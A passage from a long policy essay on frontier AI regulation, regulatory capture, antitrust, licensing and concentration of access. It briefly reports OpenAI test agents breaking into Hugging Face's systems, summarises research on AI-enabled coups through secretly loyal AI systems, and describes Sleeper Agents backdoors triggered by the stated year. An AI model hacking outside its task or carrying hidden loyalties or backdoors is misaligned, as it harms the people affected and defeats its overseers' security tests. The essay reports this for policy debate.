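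| $50 million | 40% | $5 million | loss of $15 million |

The largest company would hardly notice the cost, while the smallest would have to raise money every year to pay for compliance. The largest might even gain. If the law stopped competitors from taking 0.2 percent of its sales, the company would keep $200 million in revenue and $20 million in profit, enough to cover its entire compliance cost.

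Revenue, however, is a poor measure of whether a company trying to reach the frontier can afford to comply. Such a company may have almost no sales but several billion dollars from investors, much of which it will spend on computing. If one training run costs $4 billion, $20 million in audit costs adds half a percent. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* lists barriers that exist without any regulation, including access to thousands of specialised chips and to data that a handful of firms increasingly control. Given those barriers, audit costs are unlikely to be what stops the next frontier developer.

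A $20 million compliance cost could easily stop a company with $50 million in revenue that trains modest models, if the law covered it. The cost argument is therefore strongest against rules that reach companies far from the frontier, and its strength depends heavily on how lawmakers write the size exemptions. A threshold normally exempts the firms below it, so Erickson has it backwards when he writes that, with an approval process based on model size, "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not". The threshold hurts a startup later, once the startup outgrows the exemption and has to pay the full $20 million at once.

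### Waiting for approval

In August 2026 Sacks attacked a proposal for a new body to test AI models before release. The body would be modelled on the private organisation that polices US stockbrokers. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling it a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. He said China would win while models waited for their tests, and pointed out that US regulators take years to approve a new drug or aircraft.

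AI companies replace their products much faster than drug or aircraft makers do. Google released four Gemini 4 models in under two months in the autumn of 2026, so a 60-day test of the first would have ended after the last was released. A large company can keep selling its previous model while it waits. A startup with one product and nine months' cash would spend a third of that cash during a three-month wait, before earning any revenue.

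If only frontier models have to wait, companies trailing the leaders can use the time to catch up. But Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, argues that when rules apply only to labs with large legal teams, those labs get to write the rules and shut out competitors, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

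Michael Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, a newsletter on the AI industry, that two of Amodei's November principles together amount to "something close to a license to train", because an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent danger. Amodei does ask for a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions, so Le Pogam's "nothing" is a little harsh.

Critics of AI licensing often compare it to the Civil Aeronautics Board, but the comparison is imperfect. An airline needed a "certificate of convenience and necessity", which the Board could refuse on the ground that the market already had enough airlines. A safety test doesn't give an agency that ground for refusal, and in principle ten companies could pass it. But Yandle thought that regulators mostly try to minimise their own costs, including the cost of making a mistake. An official who approves a dangerous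 model will attract press coverage, while few people will hear about a good model that came out six months late. This encourages officials to move slowly, which favours companies that already have products to sell.

In 2023, when Altman was recommending licences to the Senate, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that licensing would fail. They expected powerful models to become so cheap to train that nobody could police them all, and thought licences would concentrate the industry. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet. They wrote that drastic measures based on the fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would "make things much worse" if AI turned out to be a normal technology, and recommended making society more resilient to accidents and misuse instead. Their warning depends on AI being a normal technology, and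 people who want licences generally think it will not behave like electricity.

### Who knows enough to write the rules

Few lawmakers understand how frontier models work, so they ask the people who build them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says that AI incumbents often write the rules they have to follow. The institute describes the result as "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats". This can happen without bribery or bad faith.

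Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, thinks the pattern goes back to the printing press. A new technology causes wonder, then fear, then legislation, and the companies with the most at stake shape the legislation. Agencies then struggle to change their rules because each revision means more procedure and legal risk. A rule based on how the leading AI labs worked in 2026 could stay in force long after developers had found better methods. Dickinson would rather rely on general law, such as fraud, contract and negligence law, which already applies to every firm.

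Sacks's version of the argument is about particular people. Amodei had given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as an example of the embedded evaluators he wanted in every frontier company. "Stop pretending METR is independent when it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff," Sacks wrote in September, in a post that Townhall (2026) quotes at length.

METR says it takes no money from AI companies. However, *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* (The American Conservative, 2026) reports that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years.

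A judge with such family connections would have to step aside, but the connections don't show that METR has gone easy on Anthropic. METR did investigate the Hugging Face attack, which embarrassed OpenAI, but an honest evaluator and one biased towards Anthropic would both have done that. Accenture has no such family connection, but it has a $1 billion contract to protect. If a public agency chose and paid the evaluators, the contract problem would go away, but the agency would still have to recruit from the small group of people who can inspect a frontier model, many of whom have worked for the companies that build them.

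Companies can also gain from rules that resemble what they already do. Anthropic has embedded evaluators and a trial waiting period, so a law requiring both would cost it less than it would cost a rival that has neither. This is the effect Salop and Scheffman describe for product standards, and it could occur even if Amodei doesn't intend it. The law would still burden Anthropic, because the legal wait Amodei wants is at least four times as long as the one his company has adopted.

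### Rivals in one room

Amodei wants to address the antitrust problem by involving the government. In September he wrote that it would be "helpful for the U.S. government to mediate or at least enable" discussions between the companies, a remark Erickson considers the strongest evidence for Sacks's side. Amodei also asked for a narrow waiver from antitrust law for certain conversations about safety. Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

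Each member of a cartel does best if it promises restraint and then cheats, so the members need a way to watch each other. The American Conservative's article argues that the embedded evaluators provide one. It compares them to the published freight rates that US railway cartels lobbied for, which stopped the railways from secretly undercutting each other.

Erickson also suggests a motive. The frontier companies lose money because the race forces them to spend so much, and if they all slowed down together, they could spend less without any of them falling behind. Erickson reports that Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 to 2025 and that OpenAI was on course to lose about $14 billion in 2026. Erickson is also unimpressed by exemptions for small firms. During the Great Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, promoted government-backed trade associations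 to keep prices high, and he too tried to exempt small firms by limiting the plan to those with at least 50 employees.

The comparison with a cartel is partly fair. Fudenberg and Koh found that rivals can restrain themselves more easily when they can see what the others are doing, whether they are holding back for safety or for profit. The limits they agree to are a better clue to their motive. A cap on the computing power that companies use for research would cut a major expense for all of them at once, which is roughly what a cartel would want.

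In September Amodei floated such a cap as one of two possible methods. By November, Parekh reports, he preferred the other, under which an agency blocks any model that reaches a given capability without the safety and security to match. A company that solves its safety problems first can move ahead first, so companies still have a reason to compete. Such a rule would serve a cartel poorly, as long as the cartel's members didn't decide what safety and security each capability requires.

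A cartel also fails if outsiders can undercut it. The American Conservative's writer thinks that the coordination with China Amodei hopes for would remove the cheap Chinese models that compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. Sacks says China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. If Sacks is right, an American slowdown might be a strategic mistake, but it would be a weak cartel, because customers could switch to DeepSeek.

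### Could the companies just slow down?

Sacks's advice to Amodei and Altman in September was "go ahead", since the two of them "have a duopoly on frontier intelligence".

Sacks is right that no law stops a company from delaying its own model, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both since done something like it. Anthropic has postponed training its next model and stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it gets better at detecting misuse. On the same day in November, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September. Sacks had promised that slowing down first would "buy goodwill for the next conversation", so by his own reasoning these steps should count in the companies' favour.

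Unilateral delays also weaken a company's competitive position. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because US frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it by waiting six weeks. Even a company that sincerely feared its own models would have reason to refuse to delay alone, so Sacks was wrong to say that a refusal would reveal a bid for regulatory capture.

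His advice also depends on Anthropic and OpenAI being a duopoly. Google says its newest Gemini 4 model ranks first on an index of coding agents, and Google would presumably carry on if the other two stopped for six months. The Townhall article that reprints Sacks's post agrees with him but also calls AI "among the most competitive sectors in America today", which is hard to reconcile with two firms controlling the frontier.

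In the same post where he ridiculed the two companies' worries about antitrust law, Sacks also told them that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He may think such an agreement would be legal. But a company lawyer might want written confirmation from the Justice Department, and the companies would then still be asking the government for permission.

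### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Anthropic's interest in regulation doesn't make its warnings false, just as a locksmith's interest in selling locks doesn't make him wrong when he says that burglaries are rising. His claim can be checked against police figures.

In May 2025 Sacks said that loss of control and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about", but that people were hyping them beyond any evidence. He had a point at the time, since the companies were mostly describing things that hadn't happened. Fourteen months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. By September Sacks disagreed mainly about the remedy. In a post that month he accepted that the attack had happened and said that OpenAI and Anthropic now have good business reasons to make their models more predictable, because customers want that and the companies could face huge product-liability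 claims.

A company's motives matter more when outsiders can't check its claims. "I don't see what you see in the lab," Sacks wrote. If only Anthropic has seen a frightening result, it is reasonable to discount the result somewhat, because Anthropic may benefit when people believe it, and to have someone else check. People who suspect the companies most therefore have a strong reason to want outside inspectors, as long as the companies don't choose them.

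Reed Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded from what he described as long experience of weighing corporate talk that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". In Yandle's terms they would be Baptists, though their company could still profit from regulation as bootleggers do. Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator whom Albergotti quotes, also accepts that Anthropic's employees are sincere, but he calls the company's mission hypocritical because it is building the thing it warns about. Andreessen and Sacks, on the other side, have financial interests too. Both are venture investors, and rules on AI could reduce the value of companies like the ones they back.

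### The argument about liability

If Yandle was right that companies seek protection in statutes because lawsuits are dangerous to them, a company seeking regulatory capture should want regulation to replace liability. In September, Amodei seemed to fit this pattern. Erickson noted that the first essay on pacing did not mention product liability, and Sacks accused the companies of wanting an approval process that "supersedes product liability".

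Amodei answered in his second essay, on 30 November, by asking for liability alongside regulation. According to Mynavi News's summary of his proposal, a company that followed every AI rule would still pay for harm it caused by failing to take due care. The capture theory predicts that he would ask for the opposite.

It doesn't remove the worry completely. A company that has passed every required audit can show the audits to a jury as evidence of due care, so regulation could make lawsuits harder to win even if the law granted no immunity. Congress may also write a law quite different from Amodei's proposal, and then it will matter whether Anthropic objects.

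Amodei's position on state law also fits the theory poorly. Yandle expected industries to want one uniform national standard, but Amodei wants federal law to be mostly a floor. That could still burden startups, because a federal floor would leave in place the state laws that Sacks blamed Anthropic for in 2025, and a startup that fell under several of them would pay a separate fixed cost for each.

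## Two positions that accept both worries

Some writers believe both that frontier AI endangers bystanders and that the leading companies would profit from rules they helped write. Most of them take one of two positions. Supporters of the anti-monopoly view want binding rules written without the companies' involvement. Supporters of the resilience view worry less about who builds AI and more about how well everyone else can withstand it.

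### The anti-monopoly view

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere and agrees with him that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom. He doesn't favor deregulation, because he considers the present situation, in which a handful of companies chase market share with almost nothing to restrain them, "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". But he notes that Anthropic is winning the race and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling its shares to the public. He expects Amodei to revise his proposals whenever they hinder Anthropic.

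Karpf's best argument is about salaries. Amodei wants evaluators to have desks inside each frontier company, and Karpf asks who would pay them. He keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators paid $80,000 to analyse the same data at the next desk would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they were paid $400,000, Karpf expects the money would come from funders with a large stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company's fraud came out in 2001. Bank supervisors also work among the staff they watch, but he thinks this succeeds only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

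Karpf is unfair to Amodei when he writes that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. In the same September essay, Amodei called regulation of all US frontier companies "the most effective method of pacing", a passage that The American Conservative quotes. But this doesn't refute Karpf's narrower complaint. Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, and Karpf thinks it is a mistake to let any company shape its own regulator, however good its intentions.

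People who hold this view differ about how bad the danger is. In Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), director Evan Greer wrote that nobody can really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires say", but that people should believe them about the danger. That sounds inconsistent, although the Hugging Face attack is on record whatever the billionaires say. The AI Now Institute, a public-interest AI research group, is more sceptical. According to its *Press* page, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, separates real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and prefers established risk assessment methods. Her colleague Boyan Milanov blames AI companies for failing to follow standard cybersecurity practice.

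The AI Now Institute does not favor deregulation either. Its *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* notes that companies called themselves "pro-regulation" throughout 2023, and it describes their policy promises as fickle. It also rejects the claim that the United States must leave its biggest companies alone to beat China. It argues that promoting national monopolies has not reliably made countries more competitive, though it has made some people very rich.

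Two open letters from July 2026 show why these critics refuse to pick a side within the industry. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first to sign a letter in favour of open-weight models. Four days later, employees of frontier companies asked the US government, in a letter that drew more than 1,300 signatures, to support an international effort to slow frontier development. The first approach would spread customisable AI through the economy, and the second would let the government manage the most advanced systems. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* objects that neither would change who owns the technology.

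### The exemption and the remedies

This view and the deregulation camp agree most about the request for an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in their *Washington Monthly* article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They propose a structure for safety talks until Washington has what they consider real leadership. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under Trump, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies", according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

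David Sacks would agree with most of that, including Karpf's doubts about METR, but he prefers liability to new rules. Lina Khan, who ran the FTC under Biden, also thinks existing law covers dangerous or defective AI products, but Karpf cites her point that the FTC could enforce it much more aggressively. The anti-monopoly writers want new rules as well, in place before the harm occurs.

AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests barring companies that develop AI models from related markets and chip designers from investing in AI developers. It also suggests closer review of mergers and partnerships involving the largest cloud companies. The institute prefers "bright-line" rules, which state in advance what a company may not do, so that enforcers don't have to prove harm in each case.

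A case against Google shows why. In April 2025 a court found that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the market for online advertising technology, but the remedy took until September 2026. Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to make Google sell its ad exchange and instead ordered changes to its conduct and six years of monitoring, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Seventeen months is a long time in an industry that replaces its products every few months.

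Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) reached the same preference by studying AI's supply chain, from chips to finished products. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, they conclude that important parts of the chain are already stable enough to regulate, even though the technology keeps changing, and that rules set in advance would probably work better than antitrust suits. They also suspect that some familiar complaints about AI, such as bias and loss of privacy, come partly from the lack of competition, since customers who dislike how one company handles personal data need another to switch to.

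In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) propose that Congress create one expert agency to enforce safety testing and transparency, protect data and encourage competition, because splitting up markets does not by itself make any model safer. They accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary now, but say such rules would not address the neighbouring markets that AI depends on, such as cloud computing and search.

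They also describe what happens without such a law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. The government had regulated AI anyway, in private, and a company with good contacts in Washington has a better chance in such negotiations than a startup.

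### Does antitrust law get in the way of a slowdown?

Within eight days of Amodei's essay, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI down. They built the complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's request for a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

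The Sherman Act is the main US law against agreements that restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing legal protections only partly cover such a pact. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from collaborating even when the collaboration would clearly be beneficial. If the danger is as large as Amodei thinks, defending competition law now could be a serious mistake.

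Antitrust officials such as Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, answer that the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. But the government's 2014 cybersecurity guidance, which lets companies share technical information about threats, doesn't necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate on how fast they develop AI or when they release it, according to Mondaq.

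The anti-monopoly writers have a better answer, which is that a slowdown doesn't require an agreement between companies. If Congress made every frontier developer wait 60 days, the companies would be obeying a law and wouldn't need an antitrust exemption. But Congress would have to pass that law first. Until then, companies can safely slow down only by deciding to do so separately, as Anthropic and OpenAI have to some extent done.

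The other objection is that more competitors may speed up the race. In the simplest version of the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, doubling the number of teams halves safety, but halving what a team loses when a rival wins exactly cancels that effect. A rule that stopped the winner from taking over neighbouring markets might reduce the loss, and a ban on investment by chip designers would remove some of the race's funding. Nobody has measured either effect, so this reply shows only that more competition need not be more dangerous. A safety law would still have to apply to every new competitor, and the regulator would have more companies to inspect.

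### The resilience view

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a nonprofit research group called STABL and explain its outlook with a chart. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the time organisations need to change how they work.

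Many AI chief executives score high on the first axis and low on the second because they expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues think some of the industry's harshest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI's capabilities, score the same way. People at the opposite corner know the bottlenecks well but want to keep existing institutions as they are. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both axes seriously. In medicine, for example, AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials take years, so they would ask whether regulators can speed up testing, such as by doing some of it in computer simulations.

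Narayanan and Kapoor's position grew out of *AI as Normal Technology*, which rejected the idea that AI is something like a separate species. In November they still expected human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects on society, but they said capabilities would keep improving quickly. They take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it.

Many readers found Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier essay useful on AI's economic effects but were unconvinced by its views on safety. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they explain that their economic and safety views rest on different arguments. They think jobs will change slowly because companies adopt new tools slowly. This reasoning doesn't apply to misuse, since "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process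 of organizational adoption". How much harm attackers can do depends on whether a new capability helps them more than it helps defenders, and on how well society has prepared.

A hypothetical example shows why this matters for control over who builds AI. Suppose that 100 criminal groups would each launch one serious cyberattack if they had a certain model, and that a licensing system would keep it from 80 of them.

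| Successful attacks | Anyone can get the model | Licensing keeps it from 80 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Weak defences: half of attacks succeed | 50 | 10 |
| Strong defences: one in ten succeeds | 10 | 2 |

Licensing prevents 40 successful attacks when defences are weak but only eight when they are strong, so strong defences leave much less reason to accept its effects on competition. Strong defences alone do as well as licensing alone, and they keep working if a foreign company publishes an equally good model. That matters to Kapoor and colleagues because they expect highly capable models to stay widely available. Better defences would also help against a developer's own runaway agents, since Hugging Face needed secure systems whether its attacker was a criminal or an OpenAI test.

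Even the eight attacks in this example could be too many if each one blacked out a city, and the figures apply only to a danger that someone can defend against.

Kapoor and colleagues agree with opponents of licensing that governments should not base policy on restricting who has strong models, but also with supporters of oversight that AI could transform society and that leaving things alone is not enough. They favour a "broad portfolio of defenses" that includes alignment, and they concede that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time.

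### Will the defences arrive in time?

The main objection to the resilience view is that the defences may come too late. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, find that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks. New defences have to reach many organisations, some with old computers and no security staff, whereas a rule for frontier developers has to reach only a handful of companies. Derek Thompson, whose criticism prompted the newsletter article, adds that some of AI's dangers surprise even its developers, which makes them hard to prepare for.

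Kapoor and Narayanan accept that governments have neglected resilience. They blame a sluggish federal government, and they think politicians find it easier to justify restricting AI companies than changing society at large. AI as Normal Technology presents the choice as investing heavily in resilience now or resorting later to more burdensome and less effective measures, such as trying to stop strong models from spreading. This is a good argument for starting immediately, but it doesn't help much if governments start late, because the same sluggish government would then have neither the defences nor a working system of control.

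How much time there is depends partly on whether AI can speed up its own development. Kapoor and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. The researchers see a growing gap between AI's performance on such messy work and on tasks whose results a computer can easily check, where AI has improved rapidly. Breaking into a computer system is closer to the checkable kind, since the attacker either gets in or doesn't, so the gap is less reassuring about cyberattacks than about runaway AI research.

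Another difficulty is deciding what to fund. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* gathered views from more than 50 experts, who could not agree on a definition of AI resilience. To some it means restoring files after an AI agent deletes them, and to others it means producing evidence for regulators. The article also reports that the OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for making society more resilient to AI. The anti-monopoly writers' question applies to that money too, because a foundation tied to a leading AI company may not choose the same defences as a public agency would.

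## How each side uses the concentration-of-access argument

When the two sides accuse each other of concentrating access to AI, they talk past each other partly because "access" can mean four different things.

| Kind of access | What it lets someone do | Who has it for the strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Train a new model | Companies that can spend billions of dollars |
| Weights | Copy, change and run a model without asking anyone | The developer, unless it publishes the weights |
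| Use | Send requests to a model that someone else runs | Paying customers, or only approved ones |
| Decisions | Choose who may build, obtain or use a model | Company executives and some officials |

A firm can have one kind of access without the others. PJ Media reports an investor's claim that Latham & Watkins, the second-largest US law firm, is installing open-weight models on its own servers. If that is right, nobody can cut the firm off from those models, but it cannot build a comparable one and has no say in what the next one will be like.

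Supporters of oversight mostly worry about who makes decisions, because a handful of executives choose how much risk everyone else bears. Opponents mostly worry about who can build models and obtain their weights. A licensing agency would give the public some say over decisions but make building harder, so the two sides could agree on all its effects and still disagree about whether it had concentrated access.

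### Unchecked companies

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the most alarming version of the oversight side's argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who want to seize a country by force have always needed soldiers to follow their orders and officials to keep the government running, and coups often fail because too many of them refuse. AI that is better than people at most tasks could do that work instead, so a very small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy.

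The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state or a general could replace human staff with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems, so that military robots pass every security test and later join a coup. Or a few senior people in a company or government could keep superhuman abilities in hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion to themselves, and use them to gather power.

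Nobody has built a secretly loyal army, but researchers have hidden simpler behaviour in a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Unlike these researchers, an outside auditor would not know what had been planted.

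The scenarios with robots and obedient staff depend on a government handing its army and offices to AI. A country could prevent that by keeping people in charge of weapons, without regulating AI developers. This wouldn't stop insiders from keeping the best abilities to themselves, because they could do so inside a company that has released nothing.

Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties and more government oversight of AI projects, both of which supporters of regulation favor. However, they also recommend that developers share their strongest systems with several parties and that governments buy AI for critical uses from several suppliers. They fear heads of government as well as chief executives. A law that let a president decide which models are released would restrain an ambitious chief executive, but it would also help an ambitious president gain power.

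The argument also applies to business customers. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that today's technology giants championed open access to the internet while they were small, abandoned it once they dominated, and are now doing the same with AI. When OpenAI changed how outside software connects to its GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations. Brookings proposes keeping data, computing power and models from becoming bottlenecks, a remedy closer to the anti-monopoly view than to safety testing.

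Private safety policies can also concentrate access. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people attack computers or develop biological weapons, but objects that a handful of private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier of AI. He proposes a shared research effort with enough resources to compete, though he doesn't want openness at all costs.

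### Gatekeepers

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) was an early and thorough statement of the opposite fear. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, wrote it in response to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a blueprint that Markus Anderljung and colleagues had just published.

He argues that a capable model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. A developer legally required to guarantee safety can therefore only keep the model itself from the public and offer a narrow service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company can still study the full model, adapt it and use it to build the next one, so they pull further ahead of everyone else. If AI is as powerful as the safety camp fears, everybody who wants power will then try to get the full model by purchase, theft or infiltration. A licensing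 board would decide who may build one, which would make it "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

Supporters of licensing can't answer the concentration-of-access argument by pointing to AI's dangers, because the argument gets stronger as the danger grows. But much of the concentration Howard describes has happened without a licensing law. Companies sold closed models before any rule required it, presumably because the weights are what they have to sell. Deregulation wouldn't require anyone to publish weights, though it would protect people who want to.

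Howard also wrote that developing a model can't be harmful, since models do nothing until somebody uses them, and that governments should regulate risky applications instead. The later attack on Hugging Face undercuts this claim, because the agents responsible were undergoing tests at the time. Testing is a kind of use, but it happens during development, and a rule about applications would probably have missed it.

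Marc Andreessen fears something closer to a conspiracy between the state and a few firms. He recalled Biden officials saying, in his paraphrase, that they would wrap the big AI companies in a "government cocoon", protect them from competition and dictate what they did. Sam Altman, whose company would presumably have been among those protected, disputed this description, according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration*. An earlier report, TechCrunch (2024), noted that nobody knew who else was at the meetings or how they would remember them.

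Andreessen's firm has said that it met Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, according to Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*. That does not show which of them, if any, made the remark about a cocoon. The administration's public measures were also much milder than the remark suggests. In his 2025 interview *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, Ezra Klein summed up what Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, had told him as "Everything is voluntary" apart from a request for safety data. Klein's summary does not rule out that someone made the remark in private. Andreessen had published a manifesto against AI regulation in June 2023, so the meetings can't have turned him against it.

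Andreessen argues in The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* that every society in history has been an oligarchy, because small elites can organise and large majorities cannot. If so, getting rid of regulators would only change which small group was in charge of AI. His own firm seems well placed to be that group. A former White House official told Bloomberg that the firm's chief lobbyist could veto any AI proposal in the Trump administration, according to Revolving Door Project (2026), a campaign group critical of corporate influence. This is one anonymous person's claim and deserves about the same caution as Andreessen's about the Biden officials.

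After Amodei's September essay, Vice President JD Vance said that frontier companies "begging the government to regulate them" looked to him like "a bit of a trojan horse", in remarks that Rupar (2026) posted on 14 September. But on the All-In podcast, he said he had heard from everyone he knew that Amodei was earnest and that "it's not about regulatory capture", as quoted in The Tribune's *Don't build "Frankenstein" and then ask for government regulation*.

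On the podcast, Vance complained that the companies had built "Frankenstein" and now wanted "a one-world governance structure". He also complained that Anthropic's newest models could be used for hacking, while businesses desperate for tools to defend themselves were "being denied access". Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, treats this as a "half-skeptical act" that other Republicans may copy. Even if it was an act, the complaint about defensive tools concerns the use of AI, which Howard and Andreessen discuss less, and it is directed at a company's decision.

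It is also hard to satisfy. Attackers and defenders can both use a model that finds security holes, so Anthropic can't supply only the defenders unless it checks who is asking. A column in Townhall (2026) sides with Vance but adds that the law shouldn't force any company to give its competitors such tools, which leaves the decision with Anthropic.

### The market without strong federal rules

The United States has had no strong federal law on frontier AI, so its market gives some idea of how concentrated AI becomes without one.

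Building frontier AI is very expensive. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Not all of this is for AI, but the total of up to $740 billion is far above the roughly $410 billion the four spent in 2025. Three companies control about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, according to Brookings. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier largely by renting computers and raising money from companies like these.

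The cost of training has risen too. Howard thought in 2023 that anybody with about $100 million could train a powerful model, which even the smallest company in the Global 2000, with $7 billion in revenue, could afford. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing about 2.4 times a year. At that rate, $100 million in mid-2023 becomes about $2 billion by the end of 2026, more than a quarter of that company's revenue. Regulation did not cause this increase. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) contrasts the computers of the 1970s, which became smaller and more widely distributed, with AI, which improves by using ever more computing power, data and electricity in ever larger data centres.

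Shares of use are changing much faster, and the most quoted figure on them is already out of date. Brookings wrote in January 2026 that closed models capture about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue. It took the figure from a paper by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* describes the paper in more detail. Nagle and Yue recorded daily traffic from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a site that lets customers use many companies' models through one connection. They counted tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, each roughly a word.

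OpenRouter handles only about 1 percent of the world's spending on running AI models. Nagle says its customers are unusually willing to use open models, so closed models may have had more than 80 percent elsewhere. But companies that download a model and run it on their own servers don't appear in the data, which makes the open share look too small. The figure was a good description of one website in the summer of 2025, but Brookings presented it without mentioning the website.

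By the summer of 2026, open-weight models had reached 69 percent of the OpenRouter tokens traceable to a named model (Tunguz, *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, 2026). Their share also rose on Vercel, which runs a similar service for businesses, from 11 percent of tokens in April to 36 percent in July (Vercel, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%*, 2026). On 22 August alone it reached 62 percent (Constellation Research, *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, 2026), although that figure seems to cover more developers than Vercel's monthly one.

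Open-weight models received only 8.6 percent of spending on Vercel's service in July, though that was more than double their previous share. Anthropic alone received 65 percent of spending and handled 30 percent of tokens. The claim about revenue is still roughly right, although the claim about usage no longer holds on these services.

Token and revenue figures differ because customers give cheap models the routine work. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs about a sixteenth of the service's average price per token, and it processed more tokens in July than any other model. Token counts matter for access to models because they indicate how many people could switch if a big company cut them off, while revenue matters for access to development because it pays for the next training run.

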